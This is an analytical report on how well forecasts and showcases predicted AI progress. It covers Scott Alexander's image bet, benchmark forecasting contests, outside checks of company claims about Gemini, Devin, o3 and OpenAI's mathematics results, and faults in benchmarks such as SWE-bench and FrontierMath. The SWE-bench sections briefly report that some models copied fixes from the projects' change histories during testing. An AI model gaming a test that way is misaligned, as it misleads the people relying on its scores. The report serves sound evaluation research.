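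Forecasters had expected a win. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a generator would win during 2023, as judged by Edwin Chen of Surge. The question opened on 22 December 2022, closed on 31 December 2023 and resolved No. Metaculus shows an undated community forecast of 90% from 85 forecasters. If that was the last forecast before the question closed, the forecasters could have seen pictures from DALL-E 3 and still expected it to pass. Alexander gives a prediction-market probability of 62%. The two figures may come from different sites or different times, so neither reliably shows what people believed at the start of the year.

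One miss doesn't show that a 90% forecast was unreasonable, because such forecasts should fail one time in ten. The forecasters also had to predict how strict Chen would be. But if they judged DALL-E 3 by how good its pictures looked, they could easily have overlooked that a small bell or a key was missing.

### The win in June 2025

By late 2024, Google's Imagen 3 seemed good enough to win the bet. That December, someone posted pictures it had made, using no more than four per prompt, and counted four successes. Alexander counted three, because the raven picture wasn't stained glass and the fox had no lipstick. Three would have been enough to win, but he couldn't reach Chen to confirm the result, so he let the bet run to its deadline.

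On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won and was willing to count the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

| Generator | When tested | Prompts passed, by Alexander's count | Prompts passed, by outside judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | June 2022 | 0 | – |
| Imagen | September 2022 | 3 | 1 (Surge) |
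| DALL-E 3 | January 2024 | – | 2 (Surge) |
| Midjourney | January 2024 | – | 0 (Surge) |
| Imagen 3 | December 2024 | 3 | – |
| GPT-4o | June 2025 | 5 | Win accepted by Gwern |

GPT-4o did much better than the terms required. A generator that drew each scene correctly half the time would get all five first attempts right only about 3% of the time. So the result is good evidence that GPT-4o was fairly reliable on scenes of this difficulty, whereas barely meeting the terms would have shown little more than that it sometimes succeeded.

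### What the bet settled

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet and that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2. He objected mainly to Alexander's description of the bet as about whether AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus argued that success on a few prompts does not show general competence.

He also worried about data contamination, where test material gets into a model's training data. The five prompts had been public for three years, and a company could have trained its model on pictures made to fit them. Marcus said this was one reason he stayed out of the bet in 2022, since developers can patch any specific problem they know about.

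To show that the general problem remained, he asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first attempt, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. He wrote that he had found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour.

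In *Open Thread 390* (2025), Alexander replied that he had already dealt with every objection except contamination. His victory post had included a failure on a harder prompt, for a fox in lipstick that held a basketball, read a newspaper and had a raven on its shoulder with a key. He thought this was like a person losing track of a long instruction after hearing it once, though he admitted he could not prove it. On contamination, he answered that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty.

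One of Marcus's own examples supports that answer. GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, a scene that was not among the five prompts. So contamination is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, although a handful of new prompts can't rule out some effect. The bettors could have avoided the question by agreeing on a list of objects, places and relations in 2022 and combining them at random into prompts in 2025.

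Marcus is right that the bet did not show mastery, as Alexander's own harder prompt demonstrates. But Vitor had claimed that drawing such scenes correctly required general AI, in which case GPT-4o should have failed. Its success shows that a generator can learn to do this without the broad understanding Vitor thought necessary.

The win is a weaker reason to shorten AI timelines than it might seem. Before the bet, someone who agreed with Vitor would have taken correct pictures as a sign that general AI was close. Once it was clear that a system could draw them without being generally intelligent, the pictures became weaker evidence about general AI, even though image generators had improved.

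Marcus proposed a new bet that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. For a fair test, the parties would have to fix the number of attempts and how rare failures must be to count as hard to find.

Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had changed the terms slightly to deal with the models' limitations, claimed victory early, withdrawn the claim, apologised for it and claimed victory again, all without consulting him. Alexander accepted the criticism and apologised. This is hard to reconcile with his victory post, which had described the use of robots instead of people as something that "we agreed". The substitution did not affect the final result, because GPT-4o could draw people, but it shows how easily one party can adjust supposedly fixed terms.

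### Forecasts of benchmark scores

The contest began in August 2021, eight months before PaLM. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

MATH consists of problems from high-school maths competitions, and a system has to produce the answer itself. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, from high-school to professional level, on which guessing would score 25%. Of the other two benchmarks, Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise actions in videos, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether it can classify small pictures altered to fool it.

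In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt compared the forecasts for June 2022 with the results. The forecasters had given probability distributions, so he could check whether each result fell inside their 90% interval, the range they thought had a 90% chance of containing it.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Position relative to the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far above |
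| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Above |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Inside |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Inside |

The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 points, but it rose by 43. They had considered even a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Their median forecast for June 2025 was 52%, with a range of about 40% to 60%, so the best system reached, three years early, roughly the level they expected for that date.

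This systematic evidence for faster progress arrived in the same months as the showcases. Chinchilla, the DeepMind model that also came up in the April discussions, set the MMLU record of 67.5% at the end of March. Anyone who compared that score with the contest's forecasts in April could have seen that progress on MMLU was faster than predicted. The MATH record came from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on mathematical text. For a forecaster, Minerva's score was much better evidence of what PaLM's technology could do than PaLM's explanation of a joke about a whale. Cotra probably had this contest in mind when she mentioned faster progress on "not-cherry-picked" benchmarks.

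Steinhardt chose the benchmarks and dates before the results existed, so no lab could have picked them to look good. But the timing of one announcement greatly affected the MATH result. Google published Minerva's score on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. Had Google published it a day later, the official result would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Their error would still have become clear later, since they had predicted only 21% for June 2023.

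Adversarial CIFAR-10 was the only benchmark on which progress was slower than forecast. It measures how well a system performs when someone tries to make it fail, so it comes closer than the other benchmarks to measuring the reliability that Marcus thought was missing. The contest as a whole gave people reason to expect faster progress than they had previously expected in knowledge and maths, but not in robustness.

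### Whether the forecasters were careless

The size of the forecast error on MATH could have reflected poor forecasting more than fast progress. The prizes were small, about $20 per participant for each question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may have made their intervals too narrow.

Eli Lifland, a participant with a strong forecasting record, thought there was a 40% chance that the limit explained why the MMLU result fell outside his interval. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety, which used software without the limit, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH in 2026. The score reached in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

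A forecaster should still discount the result a little. If the intervals were sound, a score above the top of a 90% interval had about a 5% chance. If that chance would be, say, 30% with language models generally improving faster than people thought, the likelihood ratio in favour of faster progress is 6. If the intervals were so narrow that scores would exceed them 15% of the time even at the expected pace, the ratio falls to 2. The MATH and MMLU results are also not fully independent evidence, because both records came from large language models.

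Steinhardt registered his own predictions for June 2023, with his reasons, in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022). He checked them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result of 86.4% was at the 66th, both well within his expectations. Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again greatly underestimated the MMLU result.

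Steinhardt had written down his reasoning, so he could also check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had named most of the sources of improvement, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning. But he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data, and that a model that set a new record might be worse than the previous record holder in some ways. GPT-4, for instance, probably had less specialised maths training than Minerva.

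Some forecasters then overestimated progress. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a median forecast of 76.3% for June 2023 and a lower quartile of 70.7%. The actual result was just below the lower quartile. This error was modest, and scores continued to exceed the original forecasts over the longer term. According to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), the best score before 2025 was 94.8%, far above the 52% that the Hypermind forecasters had predicted for mid-2025.

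Evidence is mixed on whether forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks. But a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, summarised by Open Philanthropy, found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards expecting faster progress than occurred.

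### Direction and speed

After seeing DALL-E 2's failures in June 2022, Alexander correctly predicted that image generators would overcome them, but he expected this to take a few months and it took at least two and a half years. Part of the delay came from the bet's requirement that every detail be right. DALL-E 3 drew many simpler scenes well long before GPT-4o met the bet's terms. The people who gave a 62% or 90% chance of a win in 2023 had seen more evidence than Alexander had, but they also expected success too early.

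When an image generator includes every element of a scene but arranges them wrongly, it seems to need only a small correction, but the picture doesn't show how hard that correction will be. The benchmark forecasters had the reverse problem. MATH scores were below 7%, so it was easy to imagine slow improvement, and they had few results from which to estimate how fast scores might rise.

Errors from the same period went in opposite directions. A forecaster who reacted to the events of spring and summer 2022 by moving every AI milestone three years closer would have been about right on competition maths. But they would have expected immediate success on Alexander's five pictures, three years before GPT-4o met the terms of the bet.

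## Later showcase results that outsiders checked

Scott Alexander and Vitor agreed on the terms of their bet three years before GPT-4o drew the winning pictures. Companies rarely set terms in advance when they showcase a new AI system, so outsiders have to find out afterwards how the company got its result and whether the system can repeat it. Since late 2023, outsiders have checked about a dozen prominent claims in this way, with very different outcomes.

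### A video made from still pictures

In December 2023, Google introduced its Gemini models with a video in which someone shuffles cups, makes hand gestures and lays out a map while Gemini appears to watch and talk about it. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reported that Google had given the model still images and written prompts rather than video, and used the text of the prompts for the voiceover. For the cup trick, Google told Gemini where the ball was and then showed it images representing the cups changing places. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that when Gemini recognised "rock, paper, scissors", the prompt had included a hint that it was looking at a game.

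Google had disclosed some of this in the video's description, which mentioned reduced delays and shortened answers and linked to a blog post that gave the prompts. Android Authority covered a follow-up by Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, which showed the model taking four or five seconds to respond to a still image and some text. Because Google itself had published the method, journalists worked out what had happened in about two days.

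Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, told a conference run by Fortune (2023) that the video was "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real. Gemini did produce the words, but what impressed viewers was that it seemed to follow events as they happened, and the editing created that impression. The video was therefore no evidence that Gemini could follow live events even once, whereas a picture chosen from ten attempts does show that the generator can draw it. Gemini did gain the ability later, and by 2025 people could talk to the Gemini app about what their phone's camera showed.

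### Devin and other people's jobs

Cognition, a start-up, presented Devin in March 2024 as an AI software engineer. In one video, Devin appeared to earn money by completing a job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. About a month later, Carl Brown, a software developer with a YouTube channel, compared the video with the job advertisement, which he could do without access to Devin. According to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*, he found that Devin had not done the advertised task and had spent time fixing errors in its own code. The client who had posted the job then supported him.

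Outsiders could not measure Devin's success rate until December 2024, when Cognition opened it to the public for $500 a month. The research lab Answer.AI then tried it on 20 tasks and published the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Devin failed at 14, succeeded at 3 and had inconclusive results on 3. TweakTown reported an 85% failure rate because it counted the inconclusive results as failures. Two of the three successes came early, so the team's first impression was much better than the final results justified.

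An engineer at Liquid AI got a similar result with ten tasks on the company's chat application. tuliren (2024) reported in *Testing Devin* that the tasks cost $212 and that Devin fully succeeded only at the simplest. Across the two tests, Devin fully succeeded at 4 of 30 tasks. This figure is rough because the testers chose different tasks and marked them by their own standards, but a viewer of the launch video would have expected far more.

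Devin was still useful. Four months later, tuliren (2025) compared it to having three to five interns per engineer and had started paying for it privately, but found that it failed when a task became slightly more complex. Cognition has since reported that customers merged hundreds of thousands of Devin's proposed code changes, though that number isn't a success rate. The company describes Devin as best at clearly specified tasks that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours, which is much closer to what the outside tests found than the launch video was.

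### A score from a more expensive o3

FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems compiled by Epoch AI, a research institute. In December 2024, OpenAI said that its reasoning model o3 had scored over 25% on it, when every available model scored under 2%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, mentioned "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the run had used a lot of computing power, but didn't specify how much.

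On 18 April 2025, days after OpenAI released o3, Epoch published its own measurement of about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, described this as worse than OpenAI had originally stated. But the released version used less computing power than the December one, so Epoch's result doesn't show that OpenAI's 25% was false. The 25% is better evidence of what the technology could do at great expense, while the 10% is better evidence of what a customer would get that spring.

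People also learned after the announcement that OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not explained the relationship clearly enough. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to many of them, along with their solutions, before it announced o3. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and that Epoch had kept a separate set private. Nothing suggests that OpenAI broke the agreement. Still, readers in December thought the test was independent, and would reasonably have trusted the score less if they had known about OpenAI's role.

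### Ten "unsolved" problems and what followed

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers used GPT-5 to look for solutions to problems the site marked "open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim became stronger as people repeated it. One researcher wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

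Bloom corrected this almost immediately. On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found real solutions in published papers he had missed. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, dismissed the result as answers scraped off the internet. That understates the result's value, because solutions to such problems can be scattered through old papers that use different terms, and the mathematician Terence Tao regarded this kind of search as the most immediate use of AI in his field.

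AI solved an Erdős problem within three months of the episode, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the episode that it could not. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, tried newer models on batches of the problems. On Christmas morning, Barreto announced a solution to Problem 333, but within hours another user found that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. By 4 January 2026, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

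Later that month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems marked open. Gemini had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so searching the literature still settled more than twice as many problems as new mathematics did. In May, another DeepMind team reported solving 9 of 353 problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each. Both teams stated how many problems they had tried, so readers could see that the successes were real but made up a small share of the attempts.

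A dispute from September 2026 also concerns how much people contributed. Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Even if the discovery is sound, it could be weak evidence of what Claude can do alone. To settle that, outsiders would need a record of what the scientists told Claude and what Claude added.

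### Claims that held up

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture. OpenAI published the proof with a paper in which nine leading mathematicians assessed it and gave a simpler version. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation". Within weeks, other mathematicians had improved the result and used related techniques on other problems, which tested the ideas further.

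*About FrontierMath*, by Epoch AI, calls results like this an existence proof. The same limit applies to the next showcase, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August. OpenAI described the ten results as a selection and put the cost of each at under $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out in *1st August 2026* that the company did not mention how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

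A "confirmed" result can also have mistakes in its published text. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an automated checker, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, including one on unit distances. OpenAI's reviewers had missed them. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision. The paper is partly an advertisement for OSVerify, but the survival of the main conclusions favours OpenAI, so that part is unlikely to be invented.

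Anthropic's main success of this kind came in early September, when it announced that a group of AI agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The agents took 11 days and produced about 13 million lines of code. Experts concluded that the translation worked, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Meta had made a similar claim for 26 textbooks in May, but outsiders checked its published code and found it full of errors.

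The First Proof challenge of February 2026 had mixed results. Mathematicians set ten research problems and kept their own answers unpublished. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents its model's attempts at all ten. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company withdrew one claim it had been confident about and, after hearing from experts, judged at least five of the proofs likely to be correct. The Sociable reported that public models the organisers had tried gave confident proofs of all ten problems, but only two were correct.

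Five out of ten is a proper success rate, but it's unclear how much of it is due to the model. The rules didn't allow human help with the mathematics, but OpenAI's researchers prompted the model along the way and, as The Stack noted, did not keep clear transcripts.

### Astra on 68 open problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test designed to supply what the companies' announcements had left out. Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems that he considered important and difficult. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

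Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied software around the model, and reported them separately because they broke the fixed protocol. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the problems at least once:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
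| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra made 172 attempts at the other problems without solving any. Overall it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7%, but few individual problems had a success rate near that average, because it solved two problems every time and never solved most of the rest.

A company with the same results could truthfully have announced that its model had solved five important open problems for at most $1,400 each. But the full cost was over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, because most of the money went on failed attempts.

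The result of 2 out of 68 may also understate Astra's mathematical ability. Writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. The unit distance proof was 18 pages long, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. Bloom could choose only problems that were still open after AI companies and hobbyists had spent months working through his list, which excluded three that Astra had solved for OpenAI's August showcase. As with DALL-E 3 in Alexander's bet, a few failures don't rule out an occasional success. Epoch itself considers such breakthroughs "real but still fairly uncommon".

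### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results on open problems. It disclosed more than it had before. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and the number of problems attempted, about 4,000.

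Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems the model tried. They contrast the overall rate of 372 in 4,000, about 9%, with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so the true rate could be higher than 9%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without that list, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem the model tends to fail on.

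Mistakes came to light within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one invalidated a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

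Few people had read most of the manuscripts closely, so three withdrawals out of 722 don't establish an error rate of 0.4%. An error in one result can also undermine others that rely on it. The model's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions (whether any algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions) depends on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three arguments had an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 73%.

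About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. Lean can guarantee that a theorem follows from the stated assumptions, but a person still has to check that the theorem in the code is the one the paper claims. This is fairly easy for the model's result that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, because the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the computer check. In other cases, the code covers much less than the paper. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which catalogues the release, lists one group of nine manuscripts, including four in which Lean covers only supporting steps.

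A mismatch had already turned up in OpenAI's most famous result, its September solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in a preprint that parts of the written proof did not correspond to the Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that Anders Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The conclusion is therefore probably right, but people who study the paper aren't studying the argument the computer checked.

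In late October, OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists compared the Lean statement with the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* noted that the 1,147-page written proof was still unpublished and that the physicists did not claim to understand it fully. The harder half of the official problem remains open.

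By the end of November, specialists had examined only part of the October release. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field soon after the release and found seven relevant and one formally verified. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expected some serious errors. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had still not passed review, and one researcher whose work it simplifies doubted that anyone understood it. The same article relays a report that researchers had verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic obtained with Claude. This third-hand report is weak evidence for such a large result. If the proof is right, OpenAI's weaker claim about the zeta function's zeros must also be true.

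### How the claims turned out

| Claim | Time until an outside check | Outcome | Whether the ability arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini video | About two days | Staged or edited | By 2025 |
| Devin | One month for the Upwork video; ten for a success rate | Upwork job misdescribed; general ability true but unrepresentative | Partly, on small and clear tasks |
| o3 on FrontierMath | Four months | True with undisclosed help or cost | Yes; OpenAI models solved open problems in 2026 |
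| GPT-5 and ten Erdős problems | Almost immediate | Correct solutions, but undisclosed help from published papers | January 2026 |
| First Proof | Within weeks | About half confirmed; human help poorly recorded | Partly shown at the time |
| Unit distance conjecture | Before the announcement | Confirmed | Shown at the time |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | Within days | Confirmed | Shown at the time |
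| Claude and the enzyme system | Within about a week | Disputed; possibly undisclosed help | Unclear |
| 722 manuscripts | One day for the first errors; many results still unchecked after seven weeks | Partly confirmed | Shown for the verified results |
| Yang–Mills theory | 15 days | Confirmed by a committee that OpenAI convened | Shown at the time |

The share of rows that describe misleading claims is not a good estimate of the share of AI showcases that mislead people. Outsiders are more likely to investigate a claim that looks wrong, and journalists are more likely to report an investigation that finds something. Suppose that 20 out of 100 showcases are misleading, and that outsiders publish checks of 80% of the misleading ones and 10% of the others. The published record then contains 16 misleading claims and 8 sound ones, so two thirds of the checked claims are misleading, compared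 with one fifth of all showcases. The bias is different in mathematics, where experts will check a proof of a famous conjecture whether or not they suspect a mistake, which adds more confirmed claims to the record.

The cases are more useful for comparing what developers disclosed. The claims that held up best had a precise statement, a complete proof or program that outsiders could examine, and an independent person who checked that it matched the statement. In the unit distance case, this check happened before the announcement. Brief caveats were much less useful. Google's note about shortened delays and Chen's remark about computing power were both accurate, but neither gave the audience enough information to interpret what it had seen.

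Forecasters need the number of attempts to estimate how often a system succeeds, and the DeepMind teams and Epoch showed that reporting it takes only a sentence. Disclosing the number did not prevent errors in the October manuscripts, however, and the unit distance proof held up even though the number was not disclosed.

These comparisons rest on few cases, and nearly all the confirmed ones are mathematical results from 2026, when models were also much stronger than in 2023. Better models and a subject that is unusually easy to check may explain the confirmations more than better disclosure does. No program can check a conversation or a robot's work the way Lean checks a proof. The nearest equivalent is an unedited recording with every prompt and failed attempt. Google published part of such a record for its Gemini video, which let outsiders tell within two days which parts of the performance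 were Gemini's.

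## How systematic evaluations mislead

Benchmarks count failures, which showcases usually leave out, but their scores can still mislead forecasters. Audits and repeat runs in 2025 and 2026 found faults large enough to change a forecast, and these faults could make a score too low or too high.

### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before programmers fixed it, and has to write a fix. It passes if the new code passes tests that the model can't see. Epoch AI once described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low, but its page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

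OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that the description left open. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things beyond the task described. One problem's description covers a single bug, but its tests cover three that the original programmers had fixed together.

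The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were more likely to be faulty because o3 often failed them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass any of those, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and part of that apparent slowdown may have come from models having few fair problems left to solve.

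An audit of failures will also mostly miss tests that are too lenient, because models pass those. OpenAI's second audit, in July 2026, covered the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests would let an incomplete fix pass.

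A simple formula shows how much this matters. If *b* is the share of broken tasks, *a* the pass rate on sound tasks and *g* the pass rate on broken ones, then

score = (1 − *b*) × *a* + *b* × *g*

The best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken and the pass rate on those could be anything from 0 to 100%, the first score is compatible with a pass rate of 0 to 33% on sound tasks, and the second with 72% to 100%. The best model's pass rate on sound tasks is therefore uncertain by 28 points. But broken tasks can't explain all of the rise, since even the least favourable case leaves a gain of almost 40 points on sound tasks.

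FrontierMath had a similar share of errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch rewrote 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set.

Errors in FrontierMath probably made models look worse than they were, because a model that solves a problem correctly is unlikely to give the same wrong answer as a faulty answer key. In January, Epoch had already found a fault in its grader for one problem in the hardest tier. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists five versions of OpenAI's models as having got that problem right once Epoch regraded their old answers. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the digital agency Digital Applied, reports that the June correction raised all models'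 scores but left the rankings mostly unchanged. If so, the errors misled forecasters who relied on absolute scores more than those who compared models.

### Solutions that models had already seen

The SWE-bench problems and the programmers' original fixes come from public projects. To find out whether models had learned these in training, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on every problem in SWE-bench Verified, in up to 15 turns per problem. For at least some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description.

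GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the record had risen in six months.

It is unclear how much exposure raised scores overall. OpenAI published selected examples of models recalling fixes but did not report how often this happened, which gives its evidence of contamination the same weakness as other selected demonstrations.

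Models can also find solutions during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' change histories. Copying could explain some of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%, but the broken tasks could not.

### The software around the model

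ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people needed. Software called a harness passes messages between the model and the game and controls how much of the history the model can still see.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traced much of the problem to the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to figure out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with "compaction", in which the model continues from a summary of the earlier history.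 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

This is a case of weak elicitation, where a test understates a model's ability because it doesn't draw out what the model can do. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, and it could watch Sol play these games while deciding what to change. But OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, so it is less likely to have tuned them for the benchmark.

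In September, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on games it doesn't publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost for six levels of reasoning effort, including these three:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
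| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction, as OpenAI had proposed. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter at the lowest setting than it did with the standard harness at the highest. The headline figures, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, are each the best of six runs. Reporting only the best run makes little difference for the adapter, because all six of its scores were above 96%. With the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so the best score alone doesn't show how much the result depended on the setting.

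Both figures are valid, but they measure different things. The standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under identical conditions. The adapter shows what Astra can do with features its developer built for it. That is closer to what customers get and probably the better guide to ability.

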